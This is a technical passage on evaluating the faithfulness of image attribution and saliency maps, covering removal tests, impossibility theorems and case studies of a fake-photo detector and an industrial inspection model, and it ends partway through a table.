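Even occlusion, the most successful method on Casper and colleagues' patches, can fail when causes interact. Suppose a judge rejects any mug with at least one sticker, and a mug has two. Covering either sticker leaves the other, so the score doesn't change and the occlusion map is blank at both. Only covering both together would reveal that the stickers caused the rejection. Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so it suits a test in which the cause is a single patch, and its success on such a test is little evidence that it would work on this mug.

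*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the difficulty is more basic than a poor choice of method. It proves that attributions that give each feature its own number can't capture some very simple functions, even ones with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead, so that two stickers could share a number.

### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

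Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on the choice of planted cause. It applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions φ_j for the features of an input x add up to the difference between the model's output there and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image:

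Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

The theorem concerns what would happen if a feature changed within some range around its present value. Suppose a judge looks at only one pixel, and its score is 0.9 at the pixel's present brightness of 0.5 and 0.1 at the black baseline. Completeness alone fixes the pixel's attribution at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the score might be flat between brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6, or it might rise steeply there. The attribution is 0.8 either way, so the user can't learn from it whether a slightly brighter pixel would change the verdict. If the score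 rose steeply around 0.5 but was also 0.9 at the baseline, the attribution would be zero even though the pixel mattered a great deal.

To state this generally, take two ways in which the output might respond to the feature, such as "not at all" and "rises steeply". The user sees only the attributions for one input and has to decide which is true of the model. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all the models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all those of the second kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

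specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. A user who always recognized every steeply rising model would have to misjudge at least one flat model every time.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range in question, as a black pixel usually does. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. If the user knows that the model is linear, the second assumption fails, and most attribution methods then give the right answer.

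The guarantee that the theorem rules out is a strong one, because it would have to hold for every possible model. Trained networks might be better behaved than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They asked, for example, whether changing a feature by up to 10% of its range would affect the output more than usual. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, however, and people who read a heat map look at regions, so these results don't show that a bright region is equally uninformative. (The theorem itself extends to groups of features.)

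The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion or Grad-CAM, because their values needn't add up to the difference from a baseline. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The values from integrated gradients and SHAP still add up to the difference between this image and the baseline, which is the property that defines those methods. In the one-pixel example, 0.8 is exactly how far the score would fall if the pixel turned black, but it shouldn't be read as a prediction about other changes.

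Users can get such predictions by making the changes and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that with enough runs this can be as reliable as users need, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. This can take many runs. In their example, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A developer who already suspects the sticker on a mug has a much easier task and can start by editing it out of one photograph.

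## Removing the marked region and judging again

A removal test consists of editing the marked region, such as a sticker, out of a photograph and running the judge again. Occlusion also hides parts of the image and reruns the judge, but it does so patch by patch to draw a map. A removal test checks a mark that already exists, whatever its source, including a box that the judge drew itself. It requires no outlined photographs, planted causes or access to the weights.

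### Two tests of one mark

Suppose a judge rejects a photograph x with a score of f(x) and marks a region R. We can remove R, or we can remove everything else:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced these measures in 2020 for text, where R is a set of words. If the verdict depended on R and nothing else, the score should collapse without R and survive with R alone. A good mark therefore has a high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. (The second name is confusing, because a low sufficiency means that the region suffices.)

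Suppose models A and B both draw a box around the scratch on the mug's handle. Erasing the scratch lowers A's score by 0.8 and leaves B's unchanged, so the same box has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 for A and 0 for B.

But a box around the whole mug would get 0.8 for both models, because it contains both the sticker and the scratch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, requires an explanation to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output "and no other regions". Neither formula penalizes a mark for including too much, so a comparison is fair only between marks of the same size.

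### When either of two scratches is enough

The mug now has a second scratch, on the rim. Judge C rejects any mug with a scratch, while Judge D tolerates one scratch but rejects a mug with two. Both give this mug a score of 0.9 and mark only the scratch on the handle. They would give 0.1 to a mug they accept.

| Judge | Score without the handle scratch | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the handle scratch | Sufficiency |
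|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (one scratch is enough) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D (it takes two) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For judge C, the removal test suggests that the mark is worthless, while the keeping test suggests that it is perfect. For judge D, the results are reversed. Both tests are working properly. The handle scratch was enough for C to reject the mug, but C would have rejected it without the scratch too. Whether the mark is a good explanation of C's verdict depends on what the owner wants to know. It correctly identifies a fault for which C rejects mugs, but if she polishes the handle and resubmits the mug, C will reject it again.

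Marking both scratches would pass both tests for both judges, but wouldn't show which rule a judge follows. Trying every combination would, but while two scratches need only four photographs, ten need 1,024. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes a less exhaustive approach, a version of a method called GLAS that removes the most important areas from the image and then searches again for secondary ones. This helps when one prominent object would otherwise dominate the map.

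### Removing a little at a time

An attribution map ranks all the pixels and has no natural boundary, so researchers usually remove pixels in stages, starting with the highest ranked, and plot the score as they go. This plot is the deletion curve. For the insertion curve, they start with a blank or blurred picture and restore the pixels in the same order. If t is the share of pixels removed or restored, the areas under the two curves are

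deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x without its top t) dt

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(the top t of x alone) dt

A faithful map should have a low deletion score, because the judge's score falls early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

Another common measure is the average score drop over the first L removals, known as AOPC (area over the perturbation curve):

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ_{k=1}^{L} [f(x₀) − f(x_k)]

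where x₀ is the original photograph and x_k is the photograph after k removals. If a score of 0.9 drops to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three steps, the AOPC is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.475. Researchers then average this over all their test images.

Removal scores can improve without better agreement with annotations. Sakowicz changed the shape of the masks in RISE, the method that covers an image with many random masks. This modestly but consistently improved insertion and deletion scores, while pointing accuracy improved only when the masks were large.

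Deletion and insertion scores mean little without a control. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a random ranking of pixels had a deletion score of 0.211 and an insertion score of 0.605 over 200 photographs of hand signs. Someone who saw only these figures might take the ranking for a reasonable explanation. Grad-CAM did better on both measures, and this comparison is more informative than either method's scores alone.

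Sometimes the control shows that most of the curve is useless. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) gives an example with three rankings, one of them random. Removing the first 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 under all three, and removing more changed almost nothing.

### Holes in the photograph

A random ranking can do that much damage because a photograph with 30% of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues point out that when the score drops, it is hard to tell whether the removal took away important features or introduced noise. A black rectangle over the scratch on a white mug hides the scratch but also adds four sharp edges and a dark shape that no real mug has.

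When the judge looks for faults, the damage from covering a region can push the score the wrong way. A black rectangle is a large departure from normal for an anomaly detector, so covering the scratch might raise the mug's anomaly score. Comprehensiveness would then be negative even if the scratch was the only reason for the rejection. The keeping test would fail too, because the detector would reject any fragment of the mug on a black background, whether or not it contained the scratch.

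One precaution is to remove random regions of the same size and see whether the score falls as far. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examined two established tests that do badly by this standard. One deletes the relevant pixels, and it failed to separate random pixels from real attribution methods. The other crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the top-ranked pixels, then checks whether the classifier gives the same answer. It couldn't clearly separate them on any of the models except a vision transformer. This isn't very surprising, because the smallest rectangle around randomly scattered pixels is nearly the whole photograph.

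### Retraining on photographs with holes

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which tests a model that has been trained on images with missing pixels. The researchers compute a map for every training photograph, remove the highest-ranked pixels, and train a new model from scratch on the results. If the new model is much less accurate, the missing pixels must have carried information that it couldn't get from the remaining ones. Several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

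But ROAR tests a new model, not the one whose judgments need explaining. Suppose a faithful map of model B marks the sticker. If we remove the stickers from all the training photographs, the new model can learn to use scratches and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the map a poor score, even though the map correctly showed what B used. So when a photograph contains two clues, ROAR measures whether a model could be trained to do without one of them, not whether the original model used it.

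Retraining can also leak information, as *F-Fidelity* (2024) warns. For example, if a map marks the handle on rejected mugs and the background on accepted ones, the retrained model can infer the verdict from the position of the holes. *F-Fidelity* proposes fine-tuning the model on photographs with random holes, unrelated to any map, and then using similar random masks in the test. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the result applies most directly if the shop goes on to use the fine-tuned version as its judge.

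### Better fills

Others leave the judge unchanged and look for a less disruptive fill, such as the average colour or a blurred copy of the region. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion and insertion depends heavily on the fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills, so the result depends less on any one of them. But all three fills look unnatural, so the average may still be misleading.

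*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) instead uses adversarial perturbations, like the changes that made a network classify a photograph of a dog and a cat as an airliner. These needn't leave a visible hole, but they test whether someone can mislead the network by altering that part of the image, rather than whether the network used the scratch.

For a mug, the best fill is probably an unscratched handle, copied from a photograph of an undamaged mug in the same position and light. The edited photograph then resembles those the judge normally sees, and the test shows whether the judge would have accepted this mug without the scratch, which the owner might want to know. Factories can replace blocks of an image in a similar way, since they photograph every part from the same angle.

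Matching content isn't always available. A detector of faked photographs might react to the pasted handle, because pasting is the kind of tampering it looks for. If a product's label is missing, there is nothing to replace, so the experimenter has to add one. An essay usually still makes sense without one sentence, but if we delete the step that created a file from a software agent's record, later steps refer to a file that doesn't exist. A judge might then reject the record for a fault that the test introduced.

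### How reliable the scores are

A removal test involves more choices than the formulas show. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts them into which comparison inputs to use, how to assess the model's response, and how to combine the results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds some practical ones, such as how large a piece to remove at a time and whether to track the score of the predicted class or the correct class.

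In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They trained a network to classify 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten categories, and made maps with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They then removed up to 100 pixels one by one, replacing them with either the average colour or random colours.

The gradient multiplied by the image had the highest AOPC with the average colour, while SHAP had the highest with random colours. The researchers also removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the score should stay high for longer if the map is good. This reversed the order of the methods, and the edge detector, which does not use the network at all, was among the best.

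Tomsett and colleagues suggest why. An edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of plain colour, which contain little information, so removing them does little harm. Filling with the average colour also doesn't really remove an edge, because painting every pixel along it the same colour leaves a line of a different contrast.

They also asked whether the test ranks the methods consistently from one photograph to the next. They treated each photograph as a rater of the methods and calculated Krippendorff's alpha,

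α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement they observed between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, whose consistently poor rank had made the photographs seem to agree more.

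This matters most for individual verdicts. The method with the best average over 10,000 photographs can still give a worse map than its rivals for the one mug in dispute. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one set of photographs, and they present their results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend repeating the checks on one's own model and data.

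Some of the inconsistency may come from averaging the results of a test that is simple in a single case. When someone erases the sticker and B accepts the mug, the result depends on whether the edit changed anything else, not on a ranking of 1,024 pixels. The developer can check for other changes by making the edit in two or three different ways.

### A detector trained to pass the test

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EviDet*, made removal part of a judge's training. EviDet classifies a photograph as real, fully synthetic or tampered, and the last two count as fake. It divides the photograph into a 32 by 32 grid and gives each patch i an evidence score e_i between 0 and 1. It also computes a list of features f_i for each patch, and its classifier receives their weighted average:

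F = Σ_i (1 + e_i) · f_i / Σ_i (1 + e_i)

The evidence map is therefore part of the calculation, but its influence here is limited, because a patch with a score of 1 counts only twice as much as a patch with a score of 0. Zhang and colleagues also require that intervening on the features changes the fake verdict before they accept a patch's score as evidence.

To encourage this, they run the classifier two more times during training on each fake photograph that it already recognizes as fake. One run keeps the features of the patches with high evidence scores and suppresses the rest, and the other does the reverse. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the added loss is

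loss = −log P_keep + max(0, m − (P − P_drop))

Here P is the probability of "fake" with all the patches, and P_keep and P_drop are the probabilities in the two extra runs. The first term is large if the marked patches alone don't support the verdict. The second is positive if dropping them lowers the probability by less than m, which the researchers set between 0.10 and 0.15.

They then tested the finished detector with several rankings of the patches, keeping or removing the same number of patches each time. The table shows how far the probability of "fake" fell on average.

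| Ranking of patches | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| Attention map | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Evidence map from a detector without the added loss | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |

The keeping test proves little on its own, as the sufficiency column shows. EviDet's map did no better than random patches, and removing the patches marked by the best-scoring map hardly affected the detector. Random patches probably do well because the evidence is redundant. An image generator may leave traces all over a picture, so any large sample of patches will include some of them. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained with only the first term of the loss, keeping only the marked patches lowered the score by 0.011, but removing them lowered it by only 0.131.

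Comprehensiveness separates the rankings much better. The fall of 0.788 is strong evidence that this detector's verdicts depend on the features at the marked patches. The comparison is less fair to the other maps. The map that scored 0.040 was made for a different detector, and even a faithful map of model A would fail if we tested it on model B. Grad-CAM described the right detector, but that detector's training had repeatedly used EviDet's map to decide what to keep and drop.

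### What it means that the test was also the training objective

If removing the marked patches destroys the verdict, the verdict depended on them, even if the detector was trained to depend on them. The detector is therefore not quite like a student who gets a good mark by practising the exam questions without understanding the subject. The training also required a fall of only 0.10 to 0.15, far less than the researchers measured. A shop might well prefer a detector trained to rely on the patches it marks.

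But the result doesn't show that evidence maps can reveal what an ordinary detector relies on. Training can lower the loss by changing the map to fit the detector or the detector to fit the map. EviDet's training makes the second more likely, because each update holds the choice of patches fixed and adjusts the features, the classifier and the weights in the average. The detector certainly changed, since its accuracy was 99.4% with both terms and 92.6% without them.

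Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a detector trained without the added loss, removing fixed shares of the patches. They again measured how much the probability of "fake" fell.

| Share of patches | Only the map's top patches kept | Only random patches kept | Map's top patches removed | Random patches removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.032 | −0.003 |
| 20% | 0.553 | −0.053 | 0.404 | −0.012 |
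| 50% | 0.077 | 0.068 | 0.710 | 0.054 |

Removing the top fifth of the patches lowered the probability by 0.404, while removing a random fifth did not change it. This is the study's best evidence for the map, because nobody had trained this detector to pass this test.

The results of the keeping test are stranger. When only a random 5% of the patches were kept, the detector was almost as confident as before that the picture was fake. When only the 5% that the map ranked highest were kept, it lost most of that confidence. Redundant evidence might explain part of this. The detector may also tend towards "fake" when most of the features are missing, since two of its three answers count as fake. Running it with every patch removed would show whether it does. If so, random patches pass the keeping test because they contain too little to change the default answer.

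The removal results also don't establish which part of the photograph the verdict depended on. Zhang and colleagues removed features instead of pixels to avoid leaving holes in the image. But the features come from a transformer, which computes each patch's features using information from the other patches. It could gather evidence from the whole picture and store it in the features of the marked patches. Removing those features would then destroy the verdict even if the evidence had come from elsewhere. The map's good overlap with the edited areas of tampered photographs doesn't rule this out either, because the map was trained using outlines of those areas. Editing the pixels would be a better check.

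The two interventions can also be used to check a single photograph. Of the pictures that EviDet classed as fake, 94.1% of the fully synthetic ones and 92.9% of the tampered ones passed both tests. But the removal test only required the predicted probability that a picture was fake to fall by 0.1. A picture whose probability fell from 0.99 to 0.89 would pass, even though the detector would still class it as fake.

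### Hiding the only answer in the picture

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, removed parts of the image itself. Their model, DLR, answers a question about a picture by working through smaller questions, and a component attends to the relevant parts of the image for each one. They tested it on V\* Bench, a set of questions about small details and the relative positions of objects.

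DLR answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. When the researchers masked the regions with the most attention, accuracy fell to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%, so masking in general explains only a small part of the fall. They concluded that the attention faithfully captures the regions critical to the model's predictions.

Suppose a question asks for the colour of a cup on a distant table. If the mask covers the cup, nobody can answer by looking at the picture. The fall in accuracy then shows that the attention map found the cup, but a person could have drawn the same mask after reading the question, without running DLR. The result does rule out that DLR was guessing the colour from the rest of the scene. But for questions written so that the answer is in one small place, any model that scores 83.8% almost has to look there.

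How much the removal test can show depends partly on the question. If only one region contains the answer, a plausible map and a faithful map of a successful model mark the same region, so removing it can't tell us which kind we have. The scratched mug is a better test because it also has a sticker, which gives the judge a second possible reason for the same verdict.

As a further control, Zhu and colleagues could mask the object that each question asks about and see whether accuracy falls as far. They could also test a different model on the pictures masked using DLR's attention. If that model's accuracy collapsed too, the map would mainly describe what the questions require. Comparing 36.5% with the score for guessing would show how much usable evidence remained.

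Measuring accuracy also leaves out the cases where an explanation would be most useful. DLR got 16.2% of the questions wrong before any masking, and masking the region marked for a wrong answer can't lower accuracy on that question. Counting how often the answer *changed* would include these mistakes and be closer to what the owner of a wrongly rejected mug needs to know.

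## Two rejecting systems examined closely

Most of the experiments so far applied one kind of test, often to a network built for the experiment. Two studies from 2026 each applied several kinds of test to a single system with a practical purpose. One system screens marketplace photographs for AI-generated fakes, and the other inspects manufactured parts.

### A detector that recognized file formats

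Kuturin and colleagues wanted a detector whose rejections could be justified on appeal. They collected 169,751 genuine photographs from product reviews and used ten image generators to make 16,776 fakes. They trained a small classifier on features from a large pretrained image network, whose weights they kept fixed. The classifier also received 44 hand-designed measurements of pixel statistics, which are sensitive to how a file has been compressed.

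No product appeared in both the training and the test photographs, so the detector couldn't succeed by memorizing products. It scored 0.9999 on the test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure combines the share of flagged photographs that are fake with the share of fakes that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.09, because 9% of the test photographs were fake.

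The researchers took the score as a warning. The site that hosted the reviews had converted the genuine photographs to a format called WebP, while the fakes were JPEG files. When the researchers converted the test fakes to WebP as well, the score fell to 0.7254. Five public detectors moved by at most 0.07 under the same conversion, which suggests that it hadn't simply destroyed the traces of generation. (This is a fairly weak check, because the best of the five had scored only 0.30 to begin with.)

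To fix this, the researchers also converted the fakes in the training set and retrained the detector. It scored 0.9976 on converted fakes, but on fakes in their original format it gave a median probability of 0.0004 for "fake" and caught only 24.7%. It had learned to recognize the researchers' conversion software. In a small hand check, it labelled every file that had passed through that software as fake, including genuine photographs.

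Putting both classes through the same last conversion finally worked. With the 44 measurements included, it raised the average score on files in their original formats from 0.680 to 0.892. The researchers had at first introduced the shared conversion and dropped those measurements at the same time, so they trained all four combinations to separate the effects. The shared conversion accounted for the whole gain.

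They did all this before drawing any maps. This order mattered because the first detector's verdicts depended on the file format, which has no location in the picture. Kuturin and colleagues point out that even a good attribution is "a faithful map of the wrong cause" if the detector relies on such a shortcut.

The final detector still responds somewhat to compression. The researchers scored 3,000 test files under eight different histories of saving and compression, and 33.0% of all the files and 59.1% of the fakes crossed the rejection threshold under some histories but not others. A forger might therefore get a rejected picture accepted by saving it again, and no mark on the picture would reveal this.

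### Seventeen maps against a control

Kuturin and colleagues ran a staged removal test on each map, filling the removed areas with blur. For each photograph, they subtracted a control map's average score drop from that of the map being tested. They accepted a map as an explanation only if it beat the best control map on average and the 95% interval around its advantage lay entirely above zero. If the interval included zero, the advantage might be due to the particular photographs in the sample.

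The control maps showed random noise, a blob at the centre, or the image's edges. The test set contained 200 photographs in which an AI tool had inserted or repainted something, and 60 wholly generated images. The researchers also had a record of the region the tool was asked to change in each edited photograph, so they could test removal and localization on the same maps.

Fifteen of the seventeen maps came from attribution methods, and the other two were the centre blob and the edge map. Twelve of the fifteen beat random noise on the edited photographs, and eight did on the generated ones. RISE and occlusion beat it by the most. The centre blob, the edge map and the three gradient-based versions of class activation mapping did not beat it on either set.

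The table gives some of the results. Overlap here is average precision, which is high if the map ranks pixels inside the edited region above those outside it.

| Map | Advantage over noise, edited | Advantage over noise, generated | Overlap with edit | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
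| Pool decomposition | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.138 | 0.240 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edges | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Random noise | – | – | 0.170 | 0.075 |

The region ensemble and pool decomposition are the researchers' own methods. The ensemble combines three maps and fits the result to connected areas of similar pixels, so that it marks whole objects instead of square patches. Pool decomposition estimates how much each patch contributed when the network merged its patches into one list of features.

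Localization and removal tests rank the maps differently. Pool decomposition passed the removal test on both sets, but it overlapped the edited regions less than random noise did. The centre blob had nearly the best overlap but failed both removal tests. The edge map had the highest pointing-game score, 0.650, of the methods that produced a usable map for all 200 photographs. (RISE scored 0.800, but only five of its maps had any positive values.) A platform that used the pointing game to choose among these methods would have shown its users the image's edges as evidence.

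Some of the twelve passes are less secure than they look, because the methods were compared with random noise rather than with the centre blob. On the edited photographs, the blob beat noise by 0.037, though the interval around that figure is wide. A method that beat noise by 0.045 might not have passed if the researchers had compared it with the blob.

The sample also doesn't match the study's purpose. The detector rejected only 75 of the 200 edited photographs, so most of these maps describe the scores of photographs it accepted. That is reasonable for studying what moves the score, but people appeal only after a rejection, and the results don't show separately how the maps did on rejected photographs.

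The localization scores are also flawed, because a map could miss the annotated region and still have found the edit. The annotation marks the region that someone had asked a tool to change. Kuturin and colleagues compared the photographs before and after editing and found that the tools often changed more than that. The median share of the changed area that fell outside the requested region was 34.5% for one generator and 0.19% for another. In 37 of the full set of 368 edits, most of the change was outside the requested region.

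The size of the edit matters too. When the edited region covered between 1% and 5% of the photograph, the region ensemble's overlap was 0.336 and the centre blob's was 0.290. When it covered more than 35%, the ensemble scored 0.743 and the blob 0.925, since a very large edit almost has to include the middle of the picture. (Only eight photographs had edits that large.)

### A different detector and a different fill

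The researchers had earlier run the same removal test on the detector from their failed first repair. No method's map did demonstrably better than random noise on edited photographs. Two did on generated ones, about as many as chance would produce over so many comparisons.

That detector had called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. Its score for "fake" stayed low whatever the researchers blurred, so there was little for any map to explain. RISE found no positive evidence in any of the 96. Anyone who compared the best attribution methods on this detector would have concluded that none of them worked. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking is a property of the detector. It may be more accurate to call it a property of the detector and the photographs together, because the same detector did respond to many other images.

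On the earlier detector, the ranking also changed when the researchers replaced the marked regions with the average colour instead of a blur. The region ensemble's average advantage over noise went from −0.835 to 1.798, and the two related region methods also went from negative to positive. The intervals for all three methods included zero under both fills. A few photographs dominated the averages, and one of the region methods, with an average advantage of 2.359, beat noise on only 53 of 120 photographs. Neither fill could therefore support a ranking here, so the reversal doesn't show that the average colour reveals a real advantage.

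They did not repeat this check on the final detector, so all twelve passes depend on blur. Occlusion builds its map by blurring patches, and the test then blurs the patches that occlusion ranked highest, which gives the method an advantage. The edited photographs offered a promising alternative, because the set includes the originals. Pasting the original pixels back would remove the edit without leaving a hole or a smudge. The paper discusses this kind of replacement, but its main comparison doesn't use it.

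### "A localiser, not an explanation"

Kuturin and colleagues would show moderators the region ensemble, but they describe it as "a localiser, not an explanation", even though it passed their rule on both sets of photographs. They consider the rule necessary but not sufficient, because a map that beats random noise has passed only one causal test with one kind of fill, and its advantage might disappear with another. They also ran no study with moderators, so they don't know whether the map would help anyone decide a case.

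Even calling the ensemble a "localiser" may be generous. Across all the edited photographs, its overlap with the edited region was level with that of a blob at the centre. Its overlap falls from 0.466 to 0.200 if photographs that the detector failed to reject are scored as zero, because a moderator would never see a map for them. The label fits best for small edits, where the ensemble found the region better than the blob did. Wholly generated photographs, the main kind the detector is meant to catch, have no edited region to find.

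The map a moderator would see is also a cleaned version of the one that passed the removal test, with the weakest four fifths blanked out. The cleaning raised the share of the map's brightness inside the edited region from 0.278 to 0.476, but lowered the map's overlap with that region from 0.486 to 0.434. It makes the map look more decisive without adding any information about the detector.

### A factory inspector with two kinds of attention

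The other judge is Clef-flash, one of two open-source "decision models" that the internet company Cloudflare released in October 2026. *Introducing Clef* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes them as models for high-speed classification. Given a picture and a question with fixed answers, such as whether a part has a defect, Clef-flash returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) tested whether it also locates the defects it detects.

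Clef-flash has a 9-billion-parameter multimodal model as its backbone and a much smaller head. The backbone divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid and processes it along with the question. The head computes the probabilities from the backbone's output. Anyone can draw the head's attention weights over the grid as a heat map and take it for a picture of where the judge looked. The model doesn't return these weights, so Lee recalculated them.

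On MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, the model scored 0.924 for detection, which is the chance that a random defective item gets a higher defect score than a random good one, averaged over the products. Lee had told the model only the products' names, though the benchmark may have been in its training data, which Cloudflare hasn't published. It scored lower on two other benchmarks, at 0.847 and 0.668. The probabilities it gave defective items were also too low, so the default threshold caught only 43.6% of them. A threshold based on thirty photographs of good items caught 71.2%, with false alarms on 3.6% of good items.

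Lee scored the heat maps in a similar way, by the probability that a random pixel inside the defect ranks above a random pixel outside it in the same photograph. The head's attention scored 0.391, which is worse than chance, while a blob at the centre scored 0.760. The attention map from a different photograph of the same product scored 0.561, so something about the individual photograph was pushing the attention away from the defect. The background alone doesn't explain the low score, because the score fell to 0.289 within the outline of the object.

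Results varied by product. The score was below chance for eight of the 15, above chance for one, and unclear for the other six. The score was about equally low for defects the model detected and those it missed.

Inverting the map, so that the least-attended places become the brightest, would give a score of 0.609, still well below the centre blob's. Lee rejects the idea because it would mean choosing the direction after seeing the answer, and because it wouldn't carry over to the larger Clef, whose head scored slightly above chance, at 0.549. The larger model's map was no better than a map from another photograph either. It is not known why the smaller model's attention avoids defects.

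Lee then hid all 256 image positions from the head's attention. Detection didn't change, and every photograph got the same verdict at the default threshold. If the head had been using the grid to find defects, detection should have collapsed. By the time the head reads the backbone's output, the backbone has already condensed information from the picture into a few summary vectors. The head can classify the photograph from those vectors, with little need for the grid.

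The head's attention does give some indication of which positions affect the score, though. Disturbing the 32 positions with the most attention changed the score more than disturbing 32 random positions, but the difference was only 0.005 in the model's raw score (logit), which is far too small to matter. So the map accurately describes a part of the calculation that contributes almost nothing. The earlier dispute over attention was largely about whether other weights could have given the same prediction, and here the prediction holds with no attention to the image at all.

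Lee averaged the backbone's own attention weights from the words of the question to each part of the picture. The resulting map scored 0.863, well above the centre blob, so the location of the defect is available inside the model one stage before the head.

But this map depends on what the user asks. With the usual request, which describes an industrial inspection and asks about defects, the map scored 0.862 on the photographs Lee used for this comparison. When Lee kept the description but changed the question to "Is this image in color?", the score fell to 0.613, below the centre blob's score. When Lee removed the description as well, it fell to 0.314, partly because the attention left the object altogether. The head's map barely changed under any of these requests.

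This sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault. A question about colour gives the model no reason to attend to a scratch, and a map that marked the scratch anyway would be a poor explanation of the answer. But the result does show that the backbone doesn't always attend to whatever looks odd, and that a factory can't assume the map will keep working if someone rewrites the request. Lee changed several parts of the request at once in the most drastic cases, so the experiment doesn't show which part matters most.

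### Replacing the defect

Neither kind of attention shows what the verdict depended on, so Lee also changes the photographs. Lee divides a photograph into an 8 by 8 grid, replaces one block with the matching block from a normal photograph of the same product, and measures how far the model's score for "defective" falls. The result should still look like a photograph of the product, as it does when a scratched handle is replaced by an unscratched one.

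Replacing a block that contained a defect lowered the score by 0.201 more, on average over 879 photographs, than replacing a block without one. Replacing all the defective blocks at once had a much clearer effect, reversing the verdict for 76.2% of the items that the model had correctly rejected. Replacing the same number of random blocks without defects reversed only 3.4%. When Lee instead pasted defective blocks into a normal photograph, the score rose far more than when the pasted blocks came from another normal photograph.

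So the verdicts depended on the defects, at least in these photographs, but the single-block results varied by product. For six products, replacing a defective block lowered the score more than replacing another block did. For two, cable and grid, it lowered the score less. Another six showed no detectable difference, and one was inconclusive. If every product counts equally, the interval around the average effect includes zero, so Lee doesn't extend the single-block result to products in general.

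Some of the weak results may come from changing only one block. For bottles and tiles, replacing one block had little effect, but replacing all the defective ones had a large effect. If a crack runs through four blocks, replacing one leaves three quarters of it visible, and the model can still reject the image because of what remains. For pills, neither replacement had much effect, but the model could hardly detect defective pills in the first place, with a score of 0.517.

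Lee also turned the falls in the score into a map by shading each block according to how much its replacement mattered. Although this map comes directly from the model's behaviour, it scored only 0.630 at finding defects, clearly worse than a blob at the centre. The choice of fill again made a large difference. On a subset of 150 photographs, the map scored 0.632 with blocks from normal photographs, 0.524 with blurred blocks and 0.514 with blocks painted in by software. Someone who had used only blur might have concluded that the verdict was unrelated to the defect.

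The model may still respond to anything foreign, whether or not it is a defect. Lee tried to control for this by matching the visible seams around replaced areas and by pasting in normal blocks whose pixels differed just as much. The effect remained under these controls, but they don't cover harmless unusual patterns, such as a shop sticker on a mug.

### Do the maps track the dependence?

Lee next compared each map with the block test. If a map is faithful, replacing the blocks it ranks highest should lower the score most. The table gives the average rank correlation between each map and the test, and how well each map found the defects. It includes two maps that Lee made to try to recover the location.

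| Map | Finding the defect | Correlation with the block test |
|---|---|---|
| Head's attention | 0.391 | −0.016 |
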